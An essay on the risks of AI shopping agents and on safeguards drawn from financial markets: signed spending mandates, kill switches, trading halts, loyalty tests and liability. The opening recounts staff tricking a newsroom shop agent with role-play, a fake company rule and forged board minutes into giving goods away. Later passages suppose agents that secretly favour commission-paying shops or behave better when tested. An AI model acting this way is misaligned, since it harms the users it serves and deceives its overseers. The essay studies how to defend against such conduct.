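In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let an AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, run a small shop in its newsroom. The agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the experiment in an article carried by To Vima.

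Nearly 70 of her colleagues had access to the agent, and many tried to talk it into bad deals. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited a nonexistent company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

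Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then switched to a newer model and added a second agent as a manager. Prices returned to normal until a reporter presented forged board minutes purportedly suspending the manager's powers. Both agents accepted the forgery and made everything free again.

A manager of this kind was also too lenient in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which ran in the company's own offices. It approved about eight requests to go easy on customers for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A fixed procedure helped more. The shopkeeper had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its quotes more realistic.

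People were trying to fool the agents in these shops, and Anthropic said the newsroom's agent had fewer protections than its public models. Newer models may be harder to fool. Even so, a limit is safer if it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. A till could block any sale below cost, whatever the agent had agreed to. A spending cap would not have been enough in the newsroom, because the agent also gave away goods it already had, so agents need a minimum price when selling as well as a maximum when buying.

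Limits like these should work for negotiated purchases, because one household or firm can set them for its own agent. They don't require a public price or a central marketplace, and they protect the user even if nobody else has them. A bank or digital wallet could act as the broker by checking each payment before it goes out. In experiments, some agents overspent despite clear instructions, so this check would help even when nobody is trying to trick the agent.

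### What a signed mandate can limit

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), described in LaMontagne's overview, turns a user's limits into digitally signed *mandates*. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and price. Otherwise they sign conditions in advance. In an example from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent buys two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent first has to repeat what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms it with a check such as a fingerprint.

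The documentation and AP2's *Payment Mandate* describe several kinds of limit, including these:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Price | No purchase above $200 |
| Total budget | No more than $1,000 across repeated purchases |
| Frequency | Once a month, up to 12 times |
| Seller | Only two named shops |
| Items | One pair of shoes, either red or blue |
| Date | Only in April |

The shop checks that the items match, and payment companies check the price and budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. Forged board minutes would therefore not affect the checks. The protocol also recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. In a dispute, the signed records can show what the user authorised.

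The budget applies to one mandate, not to everything the user spends. Someone who signs two mandates for different tasks, each with a $200 budget, has authorised $400. Knight had a similar gap because it set limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm. A bank could cap the total spent from one account, but not the total for a user whose agents pay from several.

A mandate's price conditions go to payment companies, not to the shop. This helps buyers bargain, because some agents in experiments paid more after revealing a budget. But one company can play several roles in AP2, so a large retailer that processes its own payments might learn the most a customer has authorised. It would be safer if another company checked the cap and told the retailer only whether the payment could go ahead.

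It is too early to say how well mandates work in practice. As of late July 2026, the software company Lumar listed early pilots of AP2 but no verified use by outside companies in live sales.

### Bad deals within the budget

A spending cap works better against large mistakes than against weak bargaining. A $400 cap stops an agent from paying $4,000 for a bicycle, but not from paying $395 when the owner would have accepted $300. Lowering the cap to $350 would limit the overpayment, but it would also block a worthwhile sale if the owner wanted at least $360.

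Some wishes are also hard to turn into a rule. Software can easily check whether two tickets cost less than $1,000, but the user would have to translate "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable seats. Without that list, they might get two tickets that are within budget but behind a pillar. If they list only the best twenty seats, they might get nothing.

A deal can be small enough to pass any sensible spending cap and still be a serious mistake. At Anthropic, an engineer asked the shop's agents to fix a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January. The contract covered only about $260 of onions, and the agents were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans contracts of this kind.

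Even a payment that passes every check can be wrong. Suppose a firm approves two possible suppliers for an order and later chooses one. A hacked agent could pay the rejected supplier if the payment company hasn't yet learned of the choice. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that suitable limits can reduce the possible loss from this problem but not eliminate it.

Caps also do little to prevent a rush by many agents at once. In the earlier example, 1,000 households' agents emptied a town's shops of rice, and every order could have been within a $50 cap.

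### Switching off an agent

A *kill switch* stops an agent immediately, whatever it is doing. It prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. If someone had disconnected Knight's program after ten minutes, the firm might still have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions to get rid of.

Someone also has to notice the problem in time. Knight's staff could see the unwanted positions growing soon after the market opened, but their screens didn't show the limits or sound an alarm. A household is even less likely to be watching, so its bank could automatically suspend an agent that placed, say, the same order ten times in a minute. The user could then check whether the orders were mistakes before the bank allowed any more.

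*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for agent markets that include a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop any agent. Tomašev and colleagues think automated systems may also need the power to stop agents, because people can't react fast enough.

Stopping one agent may not stop everything it started. Suppose an agent planning a holiday has asked a second agent to book flights and a third to book a hotel. If the user switches off only the first, the other two may still make the bookings. The overseer therefore needs a record of every task one agent has passed to another. But stopping all three at the wrong moment could leave the user with non-refundable flights and nowhere to stay. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to restart an agent after a false alarm.

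### Price bands and market-wide halts

Since 2013, a system called *limit up-limit down* has stopped shares on US exchanges from trading too far from their recent price. For most large companies, the limits are 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $20, nobody can trade it below $19 or above $21. If the best offer to sell falls to $19 and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for at least five minutes.

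The bands are wider for many smaller companies and at certain times of day. But they would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture's shares in 2010.

Another set of circuit breakers halts trading in all US shares. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

A trading halt gives people time to check whether prices are wrong and gives buyers time to return. The five-second pause in the futures market in 2010 may have helped in this way, since prices began to recover soon afterwards. But investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts.

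### The record of trading halts

Price bands worked poorly on August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, most of them funds that hold baskets of other investments. To value such a fund, a market maker adds up the prices of everything in it, which is hard when some of those shares aren't trading. Many market makers therefore offered to trade less or withdrew.

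Some funds then sold for far less than the value of the shares they held. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only about 5%. Pausing trading in one share could protect the people trading it but make other investments harder to price. Exchanges later changed their rules so they could wait longer to restart trading when buyers and sellers were still far apart on price.

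China's experience was worse. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in a leading share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, the first trading day under the new rules, the index fell 5%. The fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

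Economists call this pull towards the threshold the *magnet effect*. Suppose prices are down 6% and an investor needs cash by tomorrow. The investor might prefer to wait for a recovery, but sells now because another 1% fall would close the market until the next day. When many investors do the same, they cause the closure they feared. Other bad news was also pushing Chinese shares down that week, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the halts caused.

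US market-wide halts worked more smoothly in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold for a first halt on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, but never fell the 13% needed for a second. It ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped. After the first halt, prices could fall another six percentage points before the next one, compared with two in China. The second US halt would also have lasted only 15 minutes, so investors had less reason to rush.

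We can't tell from four halts whether prices would have fallen further without them. The pandemic was also a real reason for shares to lose value, which no pause could change. But the halts didn't set off the kind of race to the next threshold that appeared to happen in China.

### Cancelled trades and placeholder offers

Exchanges can also cancel trades made at obviously wrong prices. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges adopted clearer thresholds so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand. On the day of Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight bore the cost of the rest, which gave other brokers a strong reason to check their software.

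Cancelling a sale can harm someone who has already acted on it. Suppose a shop accidentally sells a dealer a $900 laptop for $90, and the dealer immediately agrees to resell it for $700. If the shop cancels, the dealer may have to buy another laptop for $900 to keep its promise, and lose $200. Allowing cancellation only within an hour of the sale would reduce this risk, because the dealer could wait that long before reselling.

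Shoppers already have some protection of this kind. EU law, for example, lets them return most online purchases within 14 days. This helps a user whose agent bought the wrong thing, but not a shop whose agent sold 500 laptops for $90 each.

In late 2010, US regulators also banned stub quotes, the placeholder offers that led to the most absurd prices in that year's crash. Market makers must now keep their offers within a set percentage of the best price, 8% for many shares. An online marketplace could reject listings at ten or more times the usual price, such as the $23 million textbook. This would be simple for new books, but an old book might have a high price because it is a signed first edition.

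### Who could halt a market for goods?

A market-wide halt needs a reference price, a rule for when to stop, and someone with the power to stop trading everywhere. The market for used bicycles has none of these. If one bicycle sells for $300 and the next for $200, the second may simply have a bent frame. And because the deals are private, nobody could pause them all.

Some companies could still halt part of a market.

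| Who | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| A marketplace | Sales on its own site | Sales of the same goods elsewhere |
| A payment network | Payments by agents that use it | Other payments, and reservations that need no payment |
| A model provider | Agents that run on its models | Agents that run on other companies' models |

A ride-hailing company or a marketplace for computing capacity comes closest to an exchange because it has fairly standard goods, a record of recent prices and control over its own site. It could pause automatic purchases if prices tripled within a minute. A payment network covers many more shops, but it may see only the total paid, so it couldn't tell whether the price of any one item had changed.

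A partial halt can also move a rush somewhere else. Suppose a marketplace that handles 40% of a town's rice orders pauses them for a day. If all its customers' agents turn to other shops, those shops will get about two thirds more orders than usual, which could empty their shelves.

For shops, a limit on quantity would usually be better than a halt. If the shops in the rice example had allowed only one bag per household, the 1,000 agents could have bought at most 1,000 of the 2,330 bags in stock. Other households would have bought about 300 that day, leaving roughly three days' normal supply. This limit doesn't need a reference price, and each shop can apply it without waiting for others. But the shop has to recognise when several orders come from the same household.

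It is also hard to choose a trigger that doesn't stop ordinary sales. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, orders may rise a hundredfold in a second without anything being wrong. A payment network that halted agents whenever activity jumped might shut them down every Black Friday. A narrower trigger, such as thousands of identical orders from agents that use the same model, would cause fewer false alarms but miss a rush by a more varied group of agents.

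### Slowing agents down before stopping them

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that become stricter as a problem grows. The first step could be to charge particular agents more for each transaction or limit how often they can act. The last would be to pause all "non-essential" agent activity. Possible triggers include wild price movements, a sudden rise in deals between agents, and one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. Normal activity could resume after someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

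The milder steps look more promising for shopping. Splitting up large sales prevented some crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation, and spreading out orders for rice would similarly give shops time to restock. Most users wouldn't notice if their agents had to wait an hour, and they could still buy what they needed.

The proposal is designed for a controlled market in which every agent has a registered identity and a known owner. Today's agents buy from ordinary shops across the open internet, so no overseer could apply all the steps to all of them. Tomašev and colleagues didn't test the breakers in an experiment, so the right thresholds are unknown.

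One proposal is to keep details of the monitoring system secret from agents so that it is harder to exploit. This might weaken the magnet effect, since agents couldn't race to a threshold they didn't know about. But they might rush anyway if they learned from experience that a halt often follows a price jump. Secrecy would also prevent their users from knowing how close a halt was, and exchanges publish their thresholds so that investors can plan around them.

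A full pause would also require someone to decide which purchases are essential. A payment network might identify a purchase as coming from a pharmacy, but not whether the customer is buying insulin or shampoo. Price wouldn't settle it either, since a taxi ride to a hospital costs about the same as one to a nightclub. A small factory may need a replacement part today to avoid closing tomorrow, even if the part would matter to almost no one else.

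Exempting food and medicine from a halt wouldn't fully solve this problem, because they are among the goods people are most likely to panic-buy, and the halt wouldn't stop a run on them. For such goods, limiting how much each household can buy would be safer than stopping agents from buying at all.

People could still shop for themselves during a halt if websites and checkouts stayed open to them. Having to do so would be a minor inconvenience for someone buying a television. But a blind person who relies on an agent to order groceries, or a clinic that no longer has staff to order its supplies, might have no practical alternative. Halts will become more dangerous if companies close their phone lines and ordinary checkouts because agents handle most orders.

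## Who makes sure an agent serves its user?

Spending caps can keep an agent from making a large mistake, but the agent could still favour someone other than its user. Stockbrokers have long had a similar conflict of interest. When a client orders shares, the broker chooses where to send the order, and in some countries trading firms may pay the broker to choose them.

### What brokers earn from their clients' orders

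Such a payment is called *payment for order flow*. Suppose the best standing offers for a share are $19.99 to buy and $20.01 to sell, and a client wants to buy 100 shares. Instead of using an exchange, the broker sends the order to a *wholesaler*, a market maker that trades directly with retail brokers' clients. These clients rarely know anything about the share that the wholesaler doesn't, so the wholesaler loses less to them than to traders on an exchange. It can afford to give up perhaps half a cent a share, or 50 cents on this order. It can charge the client slightly less than $20.01, pay the broker, or do both.

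In 2020 the SEC found that clients typically got about 80% of such gains and brokers 20%, but that the brokerage Robinhood had negotiated roughly the reverse split. In the example, Robinhood would get 40 cents and its client 10. Robinhood charged no commission, but the SEC calculated that worse prices had cost its clients $34.1 million more than they saved on commissions. The firm paid $65 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

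US brokers have a duty of *best execution*, which means they must make a reasonable effort to get clients the best price available in the circumstances. They can still accept payment for order flow if they disclose it. The UK has effectively banned the practice since 2012. The EU banned it in 2024, and the last exemptions ended in June 2026.

The evidence on whether these payments hurt clients is mixed. The economists Schwarz, Barber and colleagues placed about 85,000 orders through six accounts at five US brokers, sending the same order through every account at the same time. Buying and then selling $10,000 of shares cost between $7 and $46, depending on the account. The same wholesalers gave better prices to some brokers' clients than to others, and payment for order flow didn't explain the differences. But Battalio, Corwin and Jennings found in 2016 that clients' standing offers did worse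 on exchanges that paid brokers the highest rebates.

A ban on payments may therefore not be enough to get clients a good price. Disclosure has a similar limit, because a client who knows what the broker earned still doesn't know what another broker would have charged. Schwarz and colleagues had to place identical orders with different brokers to find out.

### Who else might an agent work for?

Shopping agents can have the same conflict. Suppose one shop sells a pair of headphones for $100, and another sells the same model for $104 but pays the agent's provider a 5% commission. If the agent chooses the second shop, the provider gains $5.20 and the user loses $4, which few users would notice.

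In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for companies that influence an agent without its user's knowledge. These might include the model's developer, a marketplace or an advertiser. If people stop looking at web pages, advertisers may move their budgets to AI developers, which would give advertisers a new way to influence purchases.

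Whether an agent serves its user depends largely on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides for use on its own site. A marketplace's agent is easy to use and can draw on the marketplace's data. But it may steer customers towards products that earn the marketplace more, or ignore cheaper shops elsewhere. It also makes leaving the marketplace harder, because customers may lose what the agent has learned about them.

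A bring-your-own agent can compare marketplaces, but it isn't guaranteed to serve its user either. Few people will build their own, so most will use one from a company that has to make money. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some agents could be free and funded by advertising, as search engines are. A subscription would reduce the provider's need for commissions, though the provider could still collect both. An independent agent is also of little use if the shops its user wants to compare block it.

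### Amazon against outside agents

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. It accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a human shopper, and Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that threatened its advertising, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. She thought Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

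On August 4 the appeals court cancelled the order. Amazon had relied on anti-hacking laws, which apply to whoever "accesses" a computer. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The law firm Cooley points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or one whose provider contacts the shop directly. The court did not decide whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service.

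Amazon argued that Comet might not pick the best price or product for a customer, but the court found this evidence of harm weak. Perplexity accuses Amazon of steering customers with advertisements and confusing offers. Shoppers can't tell from either claim which company would find them the better deal.

On September 10, the court again rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On September 21, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of September 20. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.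 Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

The August ruling means only that anti-hacking laws probably don't bar an agent like Comet from accessing Amazon. It doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon can still try to block them by technical means.

Pattison and colleagues think people should generally be free to use an agent wherever they could shop themselves, just as they can choose their own browser. Under their proposal, a site could restrict agents to prevent a specific harm such as fraud or overload, but not to protect itself from competition. They don't think lost advertising revenue justifies restrictions either, because people can already use ad blockers. The AI AGENT Act, a draft US bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026, is close to their proposal.

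Agents do impose costs on websites. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. A shop could charge for the extra visits instead of banning agents. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets sites charge automated visitors, according to Shahidi and colleagues. A marketplace that lost advertising income might also raise its fees to sellers, who could pass some of the increase on to shoppers.

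### Identifying agents

Every order on a US exchange comes through a firm that regulators can identify. Since 2017, the people mainly responsible for designing a US broker's trading algorithms have also had to register and pass an exam.

A shopping agent could similarly carry a digital credential that names its provider and proves that a real person authorised it. The credential would help a shop tell a customer's agent from a program that copies the shop's catalogue. But a shop that can recognise outside agents can also block them more easily, so providers have little reason to identify their agents unless shops agree to admit them.

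Identification also threatens privacy. A seller that knows who an agent represents can look up that person's past purchases and raise the price. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where people could browse anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that someone authorised it without revealing who. A marketplace could then ask for the person's name only when it needs it, for example to deliver a parcel.

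### Keeping records

Investigators took months to reconstruct the 2010 flash crash. In response, the SEC ordered a database, the *consolidated audit trail*, that follows orders for US shares and options from the customer to the final trade. By 2024 it cost more than $200 million a year to run. Critics feared that hackers could steal investors' details, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years.

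Each agent could keep its own log of the negotiation instead of relying on a central database. Every entry would include a short code calculated from the entries before it, so changing an old entry would change all the later codes. If the buyer and seller both kept the latest code, neither could secretly rewrite the log. Storing the messages would cost very little.

Such a log could still reveal an illness, a debt or the most its user would pay. It would therefore be safer to keep it on the user's own device and show it to others only in a dispute. A log of the negotiation alone also wouldn't prove that the agent was loyal. In the headphones example, it might show an ordinary purchase for $104. To expose the problem, the agent would also have to record that it had seen the same pair for $100, or that it had never checked the other shop.

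### Testing for loyalty

EU rules require trading firms to test their algorithms before using them. Most such tests look for malfunctions, but a test of a shopping agent could also look for favouritism. Testers could give the agent many nearly identical choices, as Schwarz and colleagues did.

Suppose two shops offer the same headphones at the same price, and only one, chosen at random each time, pays the agent's provider a commission. In 1,000 trials, a neutral agent should choose the paying shop about 500 times, and only rarely more than 532. An agent that chooses it 600 times is almost certainly favouring commissions. Testers could stop each trial just before payment, so the main costs would be computing and finding shops willing to take part.

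A test like this could miss favouritism that appears only in negotiations or between unlike products. A provider might also recognise the test and make its agent behave better during it, so testers would need accounts that look ordinary. They would have to repeat the test after major updates, since an update can change what an agent favours.

### Publishing prices

Exchanges publish recent trades, so investors can check whether they got a fair price. Some negotiated prices are public too. The Land Registry, for example, publishes what buyers paid for nearly every home sold in England and Wales. Marketplaces could publish the model, age, condition and final price of each used bicycle sold. An owner about to accept $300 could then see that similar bicycles had recently sold for $350.

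Publishing prices can reduce competition when there are only a few sellers. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the firms stop undercutting each other, because they could no longer offer discounts secretly. AI agents could react to published prices much faster than the concrete firms did.

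The danger is small for used bicycles because they have many sellers. For concrete, an authority could publish only averages across several suppliers, after a delay of a few months. Buyers could still tell whether they were overpaying, but a supplier would find it harder to see who had offered a discount. Averages also protect buyers' privacy, which matters more for medicines than for bicycles.

### Who is bound by an agent's deal?

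Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A user generally can't escape a deal just by saying that the agent acted alone. EU countries and the UK mostly rely on ordinary contract law, and their courts would probably reach the same result if the agent stayed within the authority its user gave it.

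Mistakes about price are harder. In 2017, a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The court looked at what the programmer of the winning software had known, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit anyone's mistake. The judgment doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but they might use similar reasoning. If they did, a buyer who told an agent to hunt for laptops mistakenly priced at $90 would have a weaker claim to keep one than a buyer whose agent found it by chance.

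Consumer law lets buyers undo some deals. Buyers in the EU and the UK have 14 days to return online purchases, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms or concert tickets for a set date, which are among the things people are most tempted to let agents buy without approval. It also doesn't apply to purchases from private sellers, such as the bicycle's owner. US federal law has no general right to return online purchases.

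Other rules protect people from payments they didn't authorise. Customers usually have to pay at most $50 of such a payment on a US credit card, €50 in the EU and £35 in the UK. But it isn't clear that a purchase counts as unauthorised if the user gave the agent permission to spend and the agent chose badly. A signed mandate would help, because it shows the limits of that permission.

| What goes wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
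|---|---|
| The agent pays $395 for a bicycle whose owner would have accepted $300 | The user |
| A payment exceeds the cap in the user's mandate | The payment company or the shop, if the payment counts as unauthorised |
| A seller's agent agrees to a price that is far too low | The seller, unless the buyer knew it was a mistake |
| The agent favours shops that pay its provider | The user, unless a regulator or court makes the provider pay |

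### When can users make the provider pay?

A new EU directive makes companies liable for harm from defective software, even if they weren't careless. EU countries have to apply it from December 9, 2026. Shahidi and colleagues describe it as the most advanced attempt so far to deal with liability for AI. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses. If an agent ordered a dangerous heater that caused a fire, the directive might help with a claim against the manufacturer, but it wouldn't help a user recover the money if the agent overpaid for a bicycle.

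Users might have a claim under their contract with the provider. The UK's Consumer Rights Act requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and EU rules on digital services can apply even when people pay with personal data instead of money. A user would have to show that the agent fell below the required standard, which would be easier if the agent ignored a clear limit than if it bargained slightly worse than a rival would have.

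Human agents also owe their clients a duty of loyalty under *agency law*, which Pattison and colleagues see as a natural framework for AI agents. For example, an agent that used its access to collect training data for its provider would exceed what its user had authorised. But software can't pay damages, so the duty would have to fall on the provider, and most providers don't promise in their terms to act only in the user's interest.

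US regulators already have some power over providers that do make such a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Pattison and colleagues suggest it could use this power against platforms that secretly block or slow down users' agents. The same power could apply to a provider that advertises an agent as working only for its user while taking secret commissions.

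### A basic agent for everyone

People who have no agent, or whose agent serves somebody else, could do badly in a market where everyone else has a loyal one. Governments could guarantee everyone a basic agent, much as EU law gives residents a right to a basic bank account.

A basic agent for households wouldn't need to run on the best model, because cheap models already avoid most bad deals, though a stronger opponent may still negotiate better terms against them. If the agent cost $2 a month, supplying 100 million households would cost $2.4 billion a year. A household that made 20 deals a year and did $2.50 better on each would gain $50, about twice the agent's annual cost of $24. But much of that gain would come from the other party, so society would gain less, except where the agent made deals possible that would otherwise have failed.

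A government that chose one supplier would create new risks. Millions of agents running on the same model could all react the same way to a rumour. A supplier that took commissions would have the same conflict of interest as before, and a state-run agent could give the government a record of everyone's shopping. A voucher that people could spend on any agent that met certain standards, which might include taking no commissions and obeying spending limits, would reduce these risks. None of this would help much on marketplaces that refused to admit outside agents.

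### Which duties work without a licence?

Brokers need a licence, which lets regulators inspect their records and, in serious cases, shut them down. No comparable system covers the providers of shopping agents, so their duties need another basis.

The duty to obey a user's limits transfers most easily, because a payment company can check a price cap without knowing anything about the provider. A ban on hidden commissions is also realistic, because it fits existing laws against deception and outsiders can test for favouritism without the provider's help. Record-keeping is possible too, as long as someone other than the provider holds a copy.

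Best execution can apply to AI agents only in a narrower form. For a share, a regulator can compare the client's price with the best public offer at that moment. For identical headphones, an agent could promise the lowest total price, including delivery, among the shops it was able to check, and list any that had blocked it. For a used bicycle, nobody could identify the best available deal, so a provider could promise only to follow the user's instructions, take no money from the other side and not reveal the user's limit without permission.

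Keeping dishonest providers out is the hardest part of broker licensing to copy. A broker that loses its licence can't lawfully carry on, but an agent provider caught cheating could return under another name. Payment companies could refuse to serve such providers, which would amount to private licensing. But some payment companies might offer their own agents, and they would then be deciding whether their competitors could do business.
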